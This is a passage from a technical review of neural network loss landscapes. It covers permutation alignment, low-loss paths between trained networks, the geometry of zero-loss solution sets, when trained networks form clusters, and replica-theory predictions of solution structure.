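In three of the four cases, the average drop was larger after alignment, though the aligned results varied by about 3 to 4 points from pair to pair. Shuffling the units at random before averaging also left accuracy high. A random shuffle removes nearly all unit-by-unit resemblance, so the shuffled networks should be about as far apart as unrelated vectors of the same length.

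Ito and colleagues' explanation doesn't require the networks to be similar. In a very wide network, the weights of one network barely respond to the activity of the other, so the averaged network carries out both computations with little interference. Its outputs are close to a scaled-down sum of the two networks' outputs. It therefore predicts nearly the same labels as averaging the two networks' outputs would, but with less confidence, which raises its loss. Ito and colleagues corrected this by rescaling the outputs before computing the loss. The effect depended on training with enough weight decay.

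A follow-up, *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026), reordered hidden units to reduce this interference rather than to make the weights similar, and obtained linear connections with less widening. It also merged a network trained only on digits with one trained only on clothing by adding their reordered weights. The merged network's predictions were close to those obtained by combining the two networks' outputs. Two networks that solve different problems can't be copies of one minimum, so successful merging is not evidence that the networks found the same solution.

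### One region, copied factorially many times?

If every run found exactly the same minimum with its hidden units in a different order, the distances between networks would be near zero after alignment. Gamst and Walker found no duplicate solutions in their toy network, and Pittorino and colleagues found large distances between their binary networks. Both results count against the claim. In standard image classifiers, the barriers that remain after alignment also count against it, although better matching might remove some of them.

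A weaker claim is that the solutions lie in one broad region, copied once for each order of the units, and that two solutions within a copy can be far apart. Sharma and colleagues point out that even this claim requires each network to have a single order that connects it to all the others at once. Most experiments choose a new order for each pair, so they don't rule out that network A connects to B in one order and to C only in another.

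Sharma and colleagues tested the stronger requirement by aligning two networks, A and B, to a third network, C, and then measuring the barrier between A and B. The barrier was much higher than when they aligned A directly to B. It fell as the networks became wider, and they conjecture that it would disappear at sufficient width, but it remained at the widths they tested, up to 256 on their scale for VGG-16 and ResNet-20.

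Alignment does find real correspondences between the features learned in different runs. Kiss and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-20 networks at 16 times the usual width and aligned them in pairs. Moving a network's weights a tenth of the way towards its aligned partner raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving them equally far in a random direction made almost no difference, and moving towards an unaligned partner lowered accuracy slightly.

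Solutions for wide, fully connected networks plausibly lie in copies of one region that differ only in the order of hidden units, at least when solutions are compared in pairs. This remains unproven for convolutional networks of ordinary width, and Benzing and colleagues' results at high learning rates suggest that some runs differ by more than the order of their units. Determining how far apart solutions are within such a region requires comparing their distances with an aligned baseline.

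## Are the solutions separate points or parts of one connected region?

Two solutions can be far apart and still belong to one low-loss region. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and its loss is (a² + b² − 1)². The loss is zero everywhere on a circle of radius 1. Two random points on the circle are 1.27 apart on average. If they are directly opposite each other, the straight line between them crosses the centre, where the loss is 1, but a path around the circle joins them at zero loss.

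With many weights, the same kind of loss, (sum of squared weights − 1)², is zero on a high-dimensional sphere. Nearly all pairs of random points on this sphere are about √2 apart, so the histogram of distances has one narrow peak, much like the Gaussian baseline. The loss is 0.25 halfway along the straight line between two such points, but they are also connected by an arc of zero loss that is only 11% longer. A high loss on the straight line therefore doesn't show that two solutions are separate, and settling the question requires a search for curved paths.

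### Two ways to find a path

In 2018, two groups found such paths between independently trained image classifiers. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, used an elastic-band method from molecular physics:

1. Place a few points, called pivots, evenly along the straight line between two trained networks.
2. At each pivot, compute the gradient of the loss and remove the part that points along the path. Otherwise the pivots would slide down towards the two ends and leave the highest stretch unsampled.
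3. Move each pivot a small step downhill in the remaining direction, then space the pivots evenly again. Repeat this for one or two thousand steps.
4. Check the loss between neighbouring pivots, and add a pivot wherever it rises well above a linear interpolation.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been fourteen rounds, with smaller steps in the later ones.

Researchers connected ten solutions for each network. Because paths can be joined, they didn't need a direct low-loss path for each of the 45 pairs. If the loss stays below 0.02 on the path from A to B and below 0.03 on the path from B to C, it stays below 0.03 on the joined path from A to C.

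Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained the path itself. They kept the two networks, w₁ and w₂, fixed and added a third weight vector, B, that bends the path between them. One version of the path is the curve

(1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)B + t²w₂

where t runs from 0 to 1. At each training step, they picked a random t, computed the loss gradient for the network at that point on the curve, and adjusted B to reduce the loss. Another version used two straight segments that meet at B.

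The table gives some of their results, including several for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The training losses for the trained curves include a penalty on large weights, so they aren't directly comparable with those for the elastic band.

| Search | Network and data | Training loss: ends | Training loss: highest on path | Test error: ends | Test error: highest on path |
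|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic band | One convolutional layer, CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| Elastic band | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Elastic band | DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Elastic band | ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 30.3% | 32.4% |
| Trained curve | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Trained curve | ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 5.7% | 6.2% |
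| Trained curve | ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.080 | 0.098 | 24.4% | 26.1% |

On the straight lines between the same VGG-16 and ResNet-158 networks, the training loss reached about 2.6 and the test error 80 to 90%.

Whether the curved paths have "no barrier" depends on what their loss is compared with. The highest loss between the DenseNet-100 networks was about five times the loss at the ends, but tiny compared with an untrained network's loss of 2.3. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, the highest loss was seven times the loss at the ends, a level the networks had passed about halfway through training. These peak losses are upper bounds, since a better search might find a path with a lower peak.

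Constant accuracy along a path is weaker evidence that two solutions are connected than constant loss. Garipov and colleagues point out that the weights of a ReLU network without batch normalisation can be shrunk almost to zero, with suitable adjustments to the biases, without changing any predicted label. Any two such networks can therefore be joined by a path through the origin that keeps good accuracy everywhere except at the origin itself, but the loss rises substantially along that path.

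The paths they found by training also pass through networks that make different predictions. On CIFAR-100, combining the predictions of 50 networks from one path gave a test error of 21.0%, compared with 22.0% for combining only the two end networks. More than one such path can join the same two networks. Two searches between a pair of VGG-16 networks that were 50 apart found paths whose bends were 29.6 apart.

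### The dimension of the zero-loss set

Low-loss paths are less surprising when a network has more weights than conditions to satisfy. Fitting one example exactly imposes one equation on the weights for each output, and each equation typically removes one dimension from the set of solutions. For a network with d weights, k outputs and N training examples, the zero-loss set therefore typically has dimension

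d − kN

Cooper (2018) proved in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* that, for networks with smooth activation functions and losses such as squared error, the zero-loss solutions typically form a smooth manifold of dimension d − kN, where d is the number of parameters, k the number of outputs and N the number of training examples. This may require an arbitrarily small change to the targets, and the set of solutions may be empty. At a typical zero-loss point, the landscape curves upwards in kN directions and is flat, to second order, in the remaining d − kN.

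For example, suppose a network multiplies its input x by three weights a, b and c, so that its output is abcx. If the only example has input 1 and target 1, the solutions satisfy abc = 1 and form a surface of dimension 3 − 1 = 2. A second example would normally remove another dimension, but one with input 2 and target 2 is an exception because it repeats the first condition, so the surface stays the same. If the second target were 2.01, there would be no solutions.

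Lipton's digit classifier had 819,557 weights. Matching ten target outputs on each of 60,000 images would impose 600,000 conditions and leave a surface of solutions with 219,557 dimensions. This is only a guide to real classifiers, because many use ReLU, which isn't smooth, and a cross-entropy loss, which never reaches zero. Cooper's proof that solutions exist covers only networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples. A follow-up, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), conjectures that they exist in much narrower networks too.

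A zero-loss surface can also have several separate pieces. The surface abc = 1 has four, one where all three weights are positive and three where only one is. As in the earlier two-weight example, any path between pieces crosses a point where the loss is 1. The surface's dimension alone therefore doesn't determine whether the solutions are connected.

### One spare unit

Reordered copies of a solution can be isolated in a network with no spare units. In the earlier example with two ReLU units, the first handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. Swapping them gradually requires the first unit's incoming weight to pass through zero. At that point only the second unit is active, and it can't handle inputs of both signs.

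A spare third unit, C, removes the obstacle. The table shows each unit's incoming and outgoing weights as A and B swap places.

| Change | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2 | −3, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Match C's incoming weight to A's | 1, 2 | −3, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Shift the outgoing weight from A to C | 1, 0 | −3, 0.5 | 1, 2 |
| Match A's incoming weight to B's | −3, 0 | −3, 0.5 | 1, 2 |
| Shift the outgoing weight from B to A | −3, 0.5 | −3, 0 | 1, 2 |
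| Match B's incoming weight to C's | −3, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Shift the outgoing weight from C to B | −3, 0.5 | 1, 2 | 1, 0 |

The output never changes, because a unit's incoming weight changes only while its outgoing weight is zero, and outgoing weight shifts only between units with the same incoming weight.

Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, used this idea to prove a general result for smooth activation functions. If the narrowest network that fits the data has only one solution apart from reordering, adding one unit to each hidden layer joins all the reordered copies into one connected set. For example, if that narrowest network has one hidden layer of two units, it has two isolated solutions, and adding a third unit makes them part of a single connected set of 12 flat pieces.

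For networks with one hidden layer, Şimşek and colleagues proved that every zero-loss solution belongs to that set for certain smooth activation functions, provided the data cover all possible inputs. They also mention an example by Kuditipudi and colleagues in which a ReLU network with more units than necessary still has isolated solutions on a finite data set. Extra units therefore don't always connect the zero-loss solutions.

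### How barriers shrink with width

It is easier to prove that solutions are connected if the loss may rise slightly along the path between them. Freeman and Bruna (2016), in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*, studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer, squared loss and a penalty on large outgoing weights. They proved that for n inputs and m hidden units, any two solutions below a given loss can be joined by a path that exceeds that loss by at most a constant times m^(−1/n). As the network gets wider, the set of solutions below any given loss therefore gets closer to being connected.

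Baturin (2026), in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved similar results for losses such as cross-entropy when each unit's incoming weight vector has length at most 1. The path from one solution to another first lengthens each active unit's incoming weight vector to 1 and shrinks its outgoing weight to compensate. In a wide layer, many of these vectors must then point in nearly the same direction. Merging units with similar vectors changes the output slightly and frees some units, which the path uses to build a small network with low loss. The path then moves all the outgoing weight to that small network. The same steps from the other solution lead to the same small network, which connects the two solutions.

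For solutions below a fixed loss level, Baturin's bound on the barrier shrinks as m^(−1/(n−1)) when there are at least two inputs. Close to the lowest achievable loss, where the small network must also be very accurate, the bound shrinks more slowly, as m^(−1/(n+1)). With one input, four hidden units are enough to remove the barrier.

These rates are too slow to explain the flat paths in image classifiers. With ten inputs, halving the fixed-level bound takes 512 times as many hidden units. That factor doubles with each additional input, and a digit image has 784 pixels. But the bounds describe the worst case, and barriers between trained networks can be far lower. In Baturin's main experiment, on small artificial problems, the largest barrier among 720 pairs of networks with at least 16 hidden units was 0.000017.

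### Many solutions around one centre

Some solutions can be connected through a common centre, without a different path for every pair. Lin, Li and Wu (2024), in *Exploring Neural Network Landscapes*, trained five networks independently, then searched for a sixth weight vector with a low-loss straight line to each of the five by minimising the average loss at random points along those lines. Between VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, the loss peaked at 6.21 on average along the direct lines and at 0.005 along the routes through the centre. For ResNet-34, the figures were 3.28 and 0.010. This arrangement is known as star-shaped connectivity because the lines radiate from the centre.

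The detour can be very small. Lin and colleagues also searched for a centre between two networks while penalising its distance from each. For two ResNet-18 networks, the resulting path was only 0.3% longer than the straight line, and accuracy along it stayed above 99.6%. A path of that length can stray from the straight line by at most 4% of the distance between the networks. The trained curves of Garipov and colleagues were at least 30% longer than the straight lines, so they probably strayed much further than necessary.

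Finding a common centre for five networks doesn't show that all solutions share one. In a proof by Lin and colleagues, a ReLU network imitates another network with M hidden units. Each unit of a random solution copies one of these M original units, and several may copy the same one. The loss stays at zero along a straight line between two solutions only if no unit has to switch to copying a different original. So k solutions can have a common centre only if, for each original, some unit copies it in all k solutions. The probability that a given unit copies a given original in all k solutions is only about 1 in M^k.

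If M is 4, the theorem guarantees a 99% chance of a common centre for two random solutions when the network is about 100 units wide, but for five solutions the width must exceed 6,000 units. Real training may produce more favourable solutions, as it did in the experiments. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024) makes the much stronger conjecture that in wide enough networks, all the solutions that stochastic gradient descent can reach share one centre, once their hidden units are suitably reordered.

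*Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) found multi-dimensional low-loss regions that connect many independently trained networks. These regions are built from shapes such as triangles and tetrahedra.

### Solutions from different optimisers

Different training methods may settle in different parts of a connected region. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares AdamW, a version of Adam with a separate weight-decay step, with Muon, a newer method that makes each matrix update act about equally strongly in all directions. If AdamW converges, its weight decay limits the size of each weight. Muon's weight decay limits how much each weight matrix can stretch any input.

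For wide enough ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Zhang and colleagues proved that the zero-loss solutions within AdamW's limits form a connected set, as do those within Muon's. The two sets may or may not overlap, but at large width zero-loss paths still connect them. In narrow networks, a barrier can separate the two sets. Zhang and colleagues constructed a network with two hidden units in which every path from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution reaches a loss of at least 0.5.

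They also trained small GPT-2 language models on five collections of text. After they aligned pairs of models trained with the same method, the loss rose by 0.18 to 0.45 on straight lines between the models but by only 0.01 to 0.06 on paths with one bend. The loss also stayed nearly flat on a path from an AdamW model to a Muon model. It was 3.51 at one end, 3.48 at the other, and no higher than 3.55 at the points they reported in between.

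This is evidence that low-loss paths don't require enough weights to fit every example. The models used to measure the barriers had about 30 million weights and trained on about 983 million tokens. That gives far more equations than weights, so by this count there should be no zero-loss surface. However, the paths connect aligned copies of the models. The 2018 searches connected image classifiers without alignment, which is stronger evidence that the original solutions lie in one region.

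### Does training follow these paths?

A low-loss path between two solutions doesn't show that training would move along it. The 2018 searches started from two known solutions, and an elastic-band search took about as much computation as training the network once. In the ring-shaped valley, the gradient always points directly towards or away from the centre. Gradient descent with small steps therefore moves straight to the ring and stops at a point determined only by the starting weights. A thousand runs would end at different points in one connected valley without any of them moving along it. In real training, noise and weight decay can also push a network along flat directions.

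A histogram without clusters does not show that minima are isolated, since runs that stop at widely scattered points in one large connected region would give the same histogram. Such a region better describes the minima of the image classifiers in the 2018 searches, at least at the loss levels that the paths reached. Failure to find a path would be weaker evidence that minima are separate, because a search can fail even when a path exists, as Freeman and Bruna note.

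### Counting minima that form surfaces

If minima form a surface, there are infinitely many of them, so "the number of minima" has to be defined differently. One option is to count the connected regions below a chosen loss level, although the count then depends on the level. The ten DenseNet-100 solutions belong to one region at a training loss slightly above 0.0026, but the search did not determine whether they are still connected at 0.001. Draxler and colleagues suggest grouping solutions by the height of the barriers between them, which would give a tree of regions that split as the level falls.

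Another option is to count endpoints that differ by more than some tolerance. A ring of radius 1 has room for about 63 endpoints spaced 0.1 apart, or 628 spaced 0.01 apart. On a surface with D dimensions, making the tolerance ten times finer multiplies the count by about 10^D. With thousands of dimensions, two runs would almost never end within a small tolerance of each other, even if the landscape had only one connected valley.

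## When do trained networks fall into groups?

Trained networks have formed clear groups in several experiments. In most of these experiments, the runs differed in more than their random seeds, for example in learning rate or training task. The exceptions involved very small networks, failed runs, or language models fine-tuned from a single pretrained model.

### Groups by learning rate

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained 200 networks of one architecture on CIFAR-10, with different starting weights and several learning rates. They compared the networks' internal representations, not their weights, using canonical correlation analysis (CCA). For one layer in each of two networks, the method has four steps:

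1. Record the activity of every unit on the same set of images.
2. Find a weighted sum of the first network's units and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible across the images.
3. Find the next most correlated pair of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones from its own network, and continue until the smaller layer has no directions left.
4. Average the correlations, giving more weight to sums that account for more of the layer's activity. The distance is 1 minus this average.

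Reordering a layer's units or applying any other invertible linear map to their activity doesn't change this distance, so two layers that differ only by such a map are at distance zero.

The networks fell into five groups based on the distances between their eighth layers, and one group was very unlike the other four. The groups matched the networks' learning rates, although all the networks had similar training loss. The groups also matched those from earlier work that measured how well networks withstood the deletion of more and more units.

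Morcos and colleagues conclude that the landscape has several minima and that training settings largely determine which one a network reaches, but their data don't show that the minima are separated by gaps. Training at a few separate learning rates would produce separate groups even if the solutions changed smoothly with the learning rate. Only networks trained at intermediate rates could show whether other solutions lie between the groups. The five groups averaged forty networks each, and the paper reports no further division within them, so by this measure different starting weights produced no groups of their own.

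### Why two shells are not two clusters

Yu and Morozov found two shells of solutions, one from each optimiser they used. They ran a quasi-Newton method to its lowest training loss and stopped stochastic gradient descent at its lowest test loss. The standard deviation of the quasi-Newton weights was 1.5 to 2.8 times that of the weights from stochastic gradient descent.

In a shell, unlike in a cluster, almost no solutions lie near the centre. The centre is the average of all the networks, and there is no reason to expect that average to be a good network.

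The mathematics of the projection explains why it separated the shells. It measures the similarity of two weight vectors x and y as

exp(−|x − y|² / N)

where N is the number of weights. For vectors at right angles, |x − y|² equals |x|² + |y|², so the similarity is exp(−|x|²/N) multiplied by exp(−|y|²/N). Each factor depends only on the length of one vector, so the main axis of the projection sorts the networks by length. In the recurrent network, which reads each image in 28 steps, the factor is about 0.94 for gradient descent and 0.58 for the quasi-Newton method. An ordinary linear projection uses dot products, which are close to zero for every pair of different networks, and so it shows no separation.

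Yu and Morozov also searched for low-loss paths between 300 random pairs within each set of 48 solutions. Each path was a straight line plus ten sine waves that are zero at both ends. They adjusted the waves to reduce the total loss at 50 points along the path, with a small penalty on long steps. The peak loss along the path was generally lower between gradient-descent solutions than between quasi-Newton ones in three of the four networks. The exception was an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Training longer with the quasi-Newton method raised the peak loss in only two of the four networks.

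They interpret the two sets as separate, unconnected surfaces in weight space. But they searched for paths only within each set, not between gradient-descent and quasi-Newton solutions. A nearly flat path joined the language models that Zhang and colleagues trained with two different optimisers, AdamW and Muon, so a similar path could also join these two sets.

### Groups by task

The weights of networks trained on different data can fall into groups. MLC@Home uses volunteers' computers to train large numbers of small networks. In its first dataset, each network has 4,364 weights and learns to predict the behaviour of one of five simple machines, or automata. According to MLC@Home's *Early peek at Dataset 1 results*, all the networks had the same architecture and settings, and only the training data differed. A plot of the first two principal components of over 40,000 networks' weights showed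 a group for each machine. A classifier given only a network's weights identified its machine 99.1% of the time.

The post doesn't specify whether the networks shared their starting weights. Clemens (2021), in *MLC@Home*, a presentation of the project, notes that two networks that do well on the same training data "might have massively different weights". This suggests, but doesn't establish, that the networks started from different weights. If they all started from the same weights, groups would be unsurprising, since training on each task would move those weights in a different direction.

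Networks trained from independent starts can still form groups, but the groups' centres can differ only in limited ways. If training treats all the hidden units in a layer alike, they all have the same average incoming weights over many runs. The centres of two task groups can then differ only in features that the whole layer shares, such as a typical bias (a constant added to a unit's input).

Groups of networks may look distinct on a map of principal components even when networks in the same group are only slightly closer to each other than to the rest. Suppose networks trained on five tasks form five equal groups, and the differences between the groups' centres account for 1% of the total variance in the weights. The remaining 99% is spread so thinly across 4,364 dimensions that the groups could easily look separate on the map. But two networks trained on the same task would be only about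 0.6% closer than two trained on different tasks. That difference is little more than half the width of the Gaussian peak, so a histogram of distances would show no second peak.

Small changes to the data had a subtler effect. MLC@Home also compared networks trained on data from an original machine with networks trained on data from a modified version of it. Classifiers could tell the two groups apart, but the groups did not separate in a plot of principal components.

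Fine-tuned models also form groups by training data. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) examined 3,360 *low-rank adapters* for image generators, covering 140 artistic styles, and found that they formed groups by style. It also cites work in which 95 fine-tuned language models formed loose groups by type of language task.

The same models can group differently depending on the measurement. *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight* (2025) reports that different language models fine-tuned on the same data developed similar standard deviations in their weight matrices, but that fine-tuning did not change how the matrices' singular values group together. The first measurement would therefore group the models by training data, and the second by the pretrained model they came from.

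### Failed runs in very small networks

Very small networks can form groups even if only the random seed differs. One example is networks trained to compute XOR, a function of two inputs that equals 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network with two hidden units and one output unit has nine weights, which is enough to compute XOR, but training often gets stuck. In 100 runs from random starting weights, few networks got all four input combinations right. A map of the final weights showed several groups, including a large one where the networks got three combinations right and a single one where they got all four right. A clustering algorithm applied to the original nine weights confirmed these groups.

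In the large group, all three units acted roughly as NOR gates, which output 1 only if both inputs are 0. Two identical NOR gates feeding a third compute OR, which differs from XOR only when both inputs are 1. Swapping the two identical hidden units leaves the weights unchanged, so this failed solution occupies only one position in weight space.

The successful networks used two different hidden units, which should have been equally likely to appear in either order, yet the order was the same in every network. With five successful runs, for example, that would happen by chance one time in 16. Either very few runs succeeded, or the starting weights favoured one order. The single successful group is therefore poor evidence that the landscape has only one good solution.

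Adding a third hidden unit made training much easier, and the first attempt succeeded. In about 70% of 20 such networks, one hidden unit was unnecessary after training. The spare unit apparently helped training reach a solution that didn't need it, much as a spare unit can connect reordered copies of a solution.

Repeated solutions are also easier to recognise in small networks. Two hidden units can be ordered in only two ways, so even a hundred runs can reach the same weights many times.

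Identical runs of larger models can also split into failures and successes. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) describes such a split in knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. In one setting, one of three runs scored only 0.9%, and the standard deviation across the three was 48.7 points. If the other two scored equally well, they must have reached about 85%. Three to six runs per setting are enough to show that such collapses happen, but too few to show how often. The scores also don't show whether the working models had similar weights.

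### Distant weights and similar outputs

The twenty minima Berg found were almost as far apart as random vectors, but their outputs were similar. On a scale from 0 to 1, the outputs of two networks typically differed by 0.053, compared with 0.41 for random outputs.

A stricter comparison uses the networks' errors. Each network's outputs typically differed from the correct answers by about 0.34. If two networks' errors were unrelated, their outputs would differ by about 0.49 (0.34 × √2). The actual difference was a ninth of that, so the networks made nearly the same errors.

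For 98% of the data points, the outputs of two minima differed by less than 0.1 on average. But each pair's largest disagreement was between 0.21 and 0.91. A difference of 0.91 means that one network was almost certain a collision produced top quarks and the other was almost certain it did not. The networks' small differences in loss did not explain these disagreements.

For classifiers, Fort and colleagues give a formula for how often two networks would predict different labels if their errors were unrelated. With accuracy a for both networks and C classes, the expected disagreement is

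2a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²(C − 2)/(C − 1)

The first term covers cases where only one network is right, and the second covers cases where both are wrong but predict different classes. With ten classes, the expected disagreement is about 58% for the small convolutional network, which has 64% accuracy, and about 19% for ResNet20, which has 90% accuracy.

Their networks from different starts disagreed less than this, but much more than successive snapshots of one run did. Fort and colleagues also made variants of each trained network, for example by moving its weights in random directions or switching off random units. The variants' predictions stayed close to the original's, even when their weights were far from the original weights. The predictions of each run and its variants therefore formed a group.

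Fifty networks trained on a problem in number theory behaved much more alike. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained transformers with about 500,000 weights to predict whether an elliptic curve has rank 0 or 1, which is roughly whether its equation has finitely or infinitely many rational solutions. Only the seed differed. Each of the 1,225 pairs of networks agreed on more than 98.8% of the test curves, and the average agreement was 99.2%.

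High accuracy guarantees much of this agreement. The networks were right about 99.1% of the time, so a typical pair could disagree on at most about 1.8% of the curves, and would disagree on almost exactly that many if their errors were unrelated. On average, pairs actually disagreed on 0.8%. Since there are only two possible answers, both networks must have been wrong on about 0.5% of the curves, compared with 0.008% if their errors were unrelated. A typical network therefore shared more than half of its errors with any other network. The remaining disagreements were similar in size for all pairs, and Konda interprets the networks as one function with small independent errors.

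The straight lines between the same networks crossed large barriers. Konda measured each barrier as 1 minus the lowest accuracy on the line, and found values from 0.18 to 0.89, with an average of 0.56. The highest value means an accuracy of 11%, far worse than guessing, so some averaged networks reversed most of the answers. Konda did not align the hidden units and attributes the barriers to symmetries of the architecture, so the barriers can't establish that the networks found different solutions.

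Networks trained from different seeds can also resemble one another internally. All fifty of these transformers gave extra attention to the inputs at prime-numbered positions, which determine the other inputs. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how four language models with different seeds respond to individual tokens. It reports that the maps had strikingly similar large-scale structure, with some unexplained differences in detail.

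Networks that agree on one set of data may disagree on another. Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on correctly labelled images and five on the same images with a fixed set of random labels. All ten reached nearly zero training loss. The networks trained on random labels gave nearly identical outputs on the training images but not on new ones. In their later layers, they were as different from one another as they were from the networks trained on correct labels.

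### Fine-tuned models that generalise differently

The clearest groups among runs with the same configuration come from BERT, a pretrained language model. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) describes 100 copies fine-tuned on the MNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started with the same pretrained weights, but the small classifier on top had different random starting weights in each copy, and the training examples came in a different order.

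All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have agreed on only about 72%, given three possible labels. But their results varied widely on a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "the actor thanked the lawyer" does not follow from "the lawyer thanked the actor", although the words are the same. Some models relied on the shared words and failed on such pairs, while others used the sentence structure.

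Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that these differences matched the structure of the loss landscape. They first compared the five best and five worst models on the shortcut test. Loss stayed low along straight lines between models in the same group, but lines between the two groups crossed a barrier, even when they measured the loss on ordinary sentences.

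The *convexity gap*, used to sort all 100 models, is the largest barrier on any part of the straight line between two models. Suppose the loss is 1 at both ends of a line, falls to 0.2 a quarter of the way along, rises to 0.8 in the middle, and falls to 0.2 again before the far end. The ordinary barrier is zero because the loss never exceeds 1. The convexity gap is 0.6 because the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.8 between the two low points.

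A clustering algorithm based on these gaps found two groups. The larger contained models that took account of sentence structure, and the smaller contained models that mostly treated sentences as unordered sets of words. Ordinary Euclidean distance between the weights behaved similarly, so the groups don't come only from the new measure. Juneja and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases or judge whether sentences are grammatical formed groups that matched how they generalised.

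More training did not merge the groups. In the paraphrase task, some models near the boundary moved towards the larger group, but models deep inside either group became more firmly part of it. The division was not perfectly sharp, because models near the boundary behaved somewhat like those on the other side. The two MNLI groups differed in their scores on ordinary sentences, but all the scores fell within a narrow range.

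*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) compared the internal representations of the two MNLI groups and found that they differed mostly in BERT's later layers. The models thus had similar features in their early layers but used them differently.

These results also show that a shared start does not guarantee that networks end up in the same region. Frankle and colleagues found that image classifiers became linearly connected if they shared a short initial period of training. The BERT models shared all of their pretraining, but differences in the classifier's starting weights and the data order were enough to put them in two separate regions.

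### Which differences produce groups?

The table sorts the main cases by what differed between runs.

| Difference between runs | Example | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate and seed | Morcos and colleagues | Five, in internal representations |
| Optimiser and seed | Yu and Morozov | Two shells, which differ in vector length |
| Training data | MLC@Home | One per task, in weights |
| Seed only, nine weights | XOR networks | Several, in weights, with different accuracies |
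| Seed only, after shared pretraining | Juneja and colleagues | Two, in weights, barriers and behaviour |
| Seed only, trained from scratch | Konda | None evident in predictions |

Equally good networks of ordinary size, trained from scratch with the same settings, did not form groups in weight space in any of these cases. Changing the settings can shift every run in the same way, for example by making all the weights larger, and no reordering of the hidden units can remove that shift. Runs that differ only in their seed usually have no such shift to separate them into groups.

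Runs that appear independent may accidentally share a seed. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) found that the training script Garipov and colleagues released uses the same seed every time by default. Two networks trained with the default settings ended up extremely close in weight space, while networks with different seeds had overlaps near zero. A collection that mixed the two kinds of run would contain a tight cluster caused only by the default seed. This finding does not establish which seeds Garipov and colleagues used for their published results.

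Groups like those among the BERT models could be harder to detect in networks trained from scratch. Fine-tuned copies of one model begin with their hidden units in the same order, so two strategies can appear as two groups of weights. In networks trained from scratch, differences in unit order could hide the same division. To detect it, researchers would have to align the hidden units before comparing weights, or test the networks on examples where the strategies give different answers.

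## When does theory predict clustered solutions?

In networks trained from scratch, differences in the order of the hidden units can hide groups of solutions. Statistical physicists avoid this problem by studying simpler models, in which they can often calculate how far apart the solutions should be. Whether the solutions in these models are clustered depends heavily on the number of training examples per weight and on whether one counts every weight vector that fits the data or only those an algorithm can find.

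### Drawing solutions at random

A typical model has N weights and P examples with random inputs and random labels. A solution is a weight vector that gives every example its correct label. Physicists let N and P grow together at a fixed ratio P/N, the number of examples per weight. Each example rules out some weight vectors, so solutions become rarer as this ratio rises. Above a critical ratio, called the capacity, there are usually no solutions.

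The standard calculation treats all solutions as equally likely and gives the distribution of overlaps between two solutions drawn at random for the same data. This distribution is the theoretical counterpart of the histogram of pairwise distances, because two vectors of length L with overlap q are L√(2(1 − q)) apart. But gradient training does not draw solutions uniformly, so the distances between trained networks can follow a different distribution.

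To include weight vectors that make some errors, physicists give every weight vector a probability proportional to e^(−loss/T), where T acts as a temperature. At low T nearly all the probability falls on the vectors with the lowest losses, and at high T the loss hardly affects the probability.

*From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (Zecchina and Perrupato, 2026) reviews the main method for such calculations. The method considers n copies of the system, called replicas, that share the same random data. It derives a formula for whole numbers of replicas and then extends it to n = 0, a step with no general mathematical justification. Mathematicians have nevertheless proved several of the method's main predictions by other means.

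### One peak, two peaks and a hierarchy

In the simplest phase, nearly all pairs of solutions have the same overlap, so the distribution of overlaps has a single narrow peak. Physicists call this phase replica symmetric because all pairs of replicas are equally close. The overlaps between random Gaussian vectors also have a single narrow peak, at zero.

If solutions fall into a few large clusters, the distribution of overlaps has two peaks, as the histogram of distances does. This is called one-step replica symmetry breaking. In some systems the clusters contain smaller clusters, which contain even smaller ones, and the overlaps spread over a range of values.

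The hierarchy is ultrametric, meaning that among any three states, the two smallest overlaps are equal. For example, two states in the same small cluster might have an overlap of 0.8, and each might have an overlap of 0.5 with a third state outside it. The three distances are then 0.63, 1 and 1 times the length of the vectors. Equidistant points also satisfy this rule, so satisfying it is evidence of a hierarchy only if the triangles formed by the states have clearly unequal sides.

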